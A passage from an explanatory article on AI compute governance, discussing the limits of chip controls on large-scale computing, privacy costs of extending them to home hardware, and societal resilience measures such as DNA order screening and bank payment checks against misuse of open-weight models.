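If the controls reached ordinary users' own computers, people might have to register a graphics card, connect it to the internet to renew its licence, and prove their innocence when the system made a mistake. Baker and colleagues avoid this by covering only large-scale computing. They acknowledge that even small-scale use of a frontier model might be dangerous, but checking it could mean intruding on consumer hardware. Extending the controls to small-scale use would bring governments much closer to the total control that Mueller describes.

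### Where no chip control reaches

None of these controls is likely to stop somebody from running a small open-weight model on a gaming card at home. Kryś and colleagues, like other researchers, call for more work on "societal resilience", which means preparing society to withstand harmful uses of AI that nobody prevented.

Such defences vary with the danger. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus. Software developers can use AI to find and repair security flaws before criminals exploit them. Banks can delay an unusual payment in case the voice that requested it was fake. These measures work equally well whether the model ran in a hyperscaler's data centre or on a home computer.

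These checks work best where an attacker needs something from another person or company, such as a laboratory supplier or a bank. They are weaker against propaganda, which can spread without passing through one, and against attacks on organisations that are slow to update their software.

Defenders also need time to prepare. Covenant-72B roughly matched Llama 2 more than two and a half years after Meta released it. If open networks stay that far behind, and companies report dangerous capabilities when they first find them, governments and businesses could have a few years before a network trains a model with the same abilities. They would have much less time if somebody published or stole the original model's weights.
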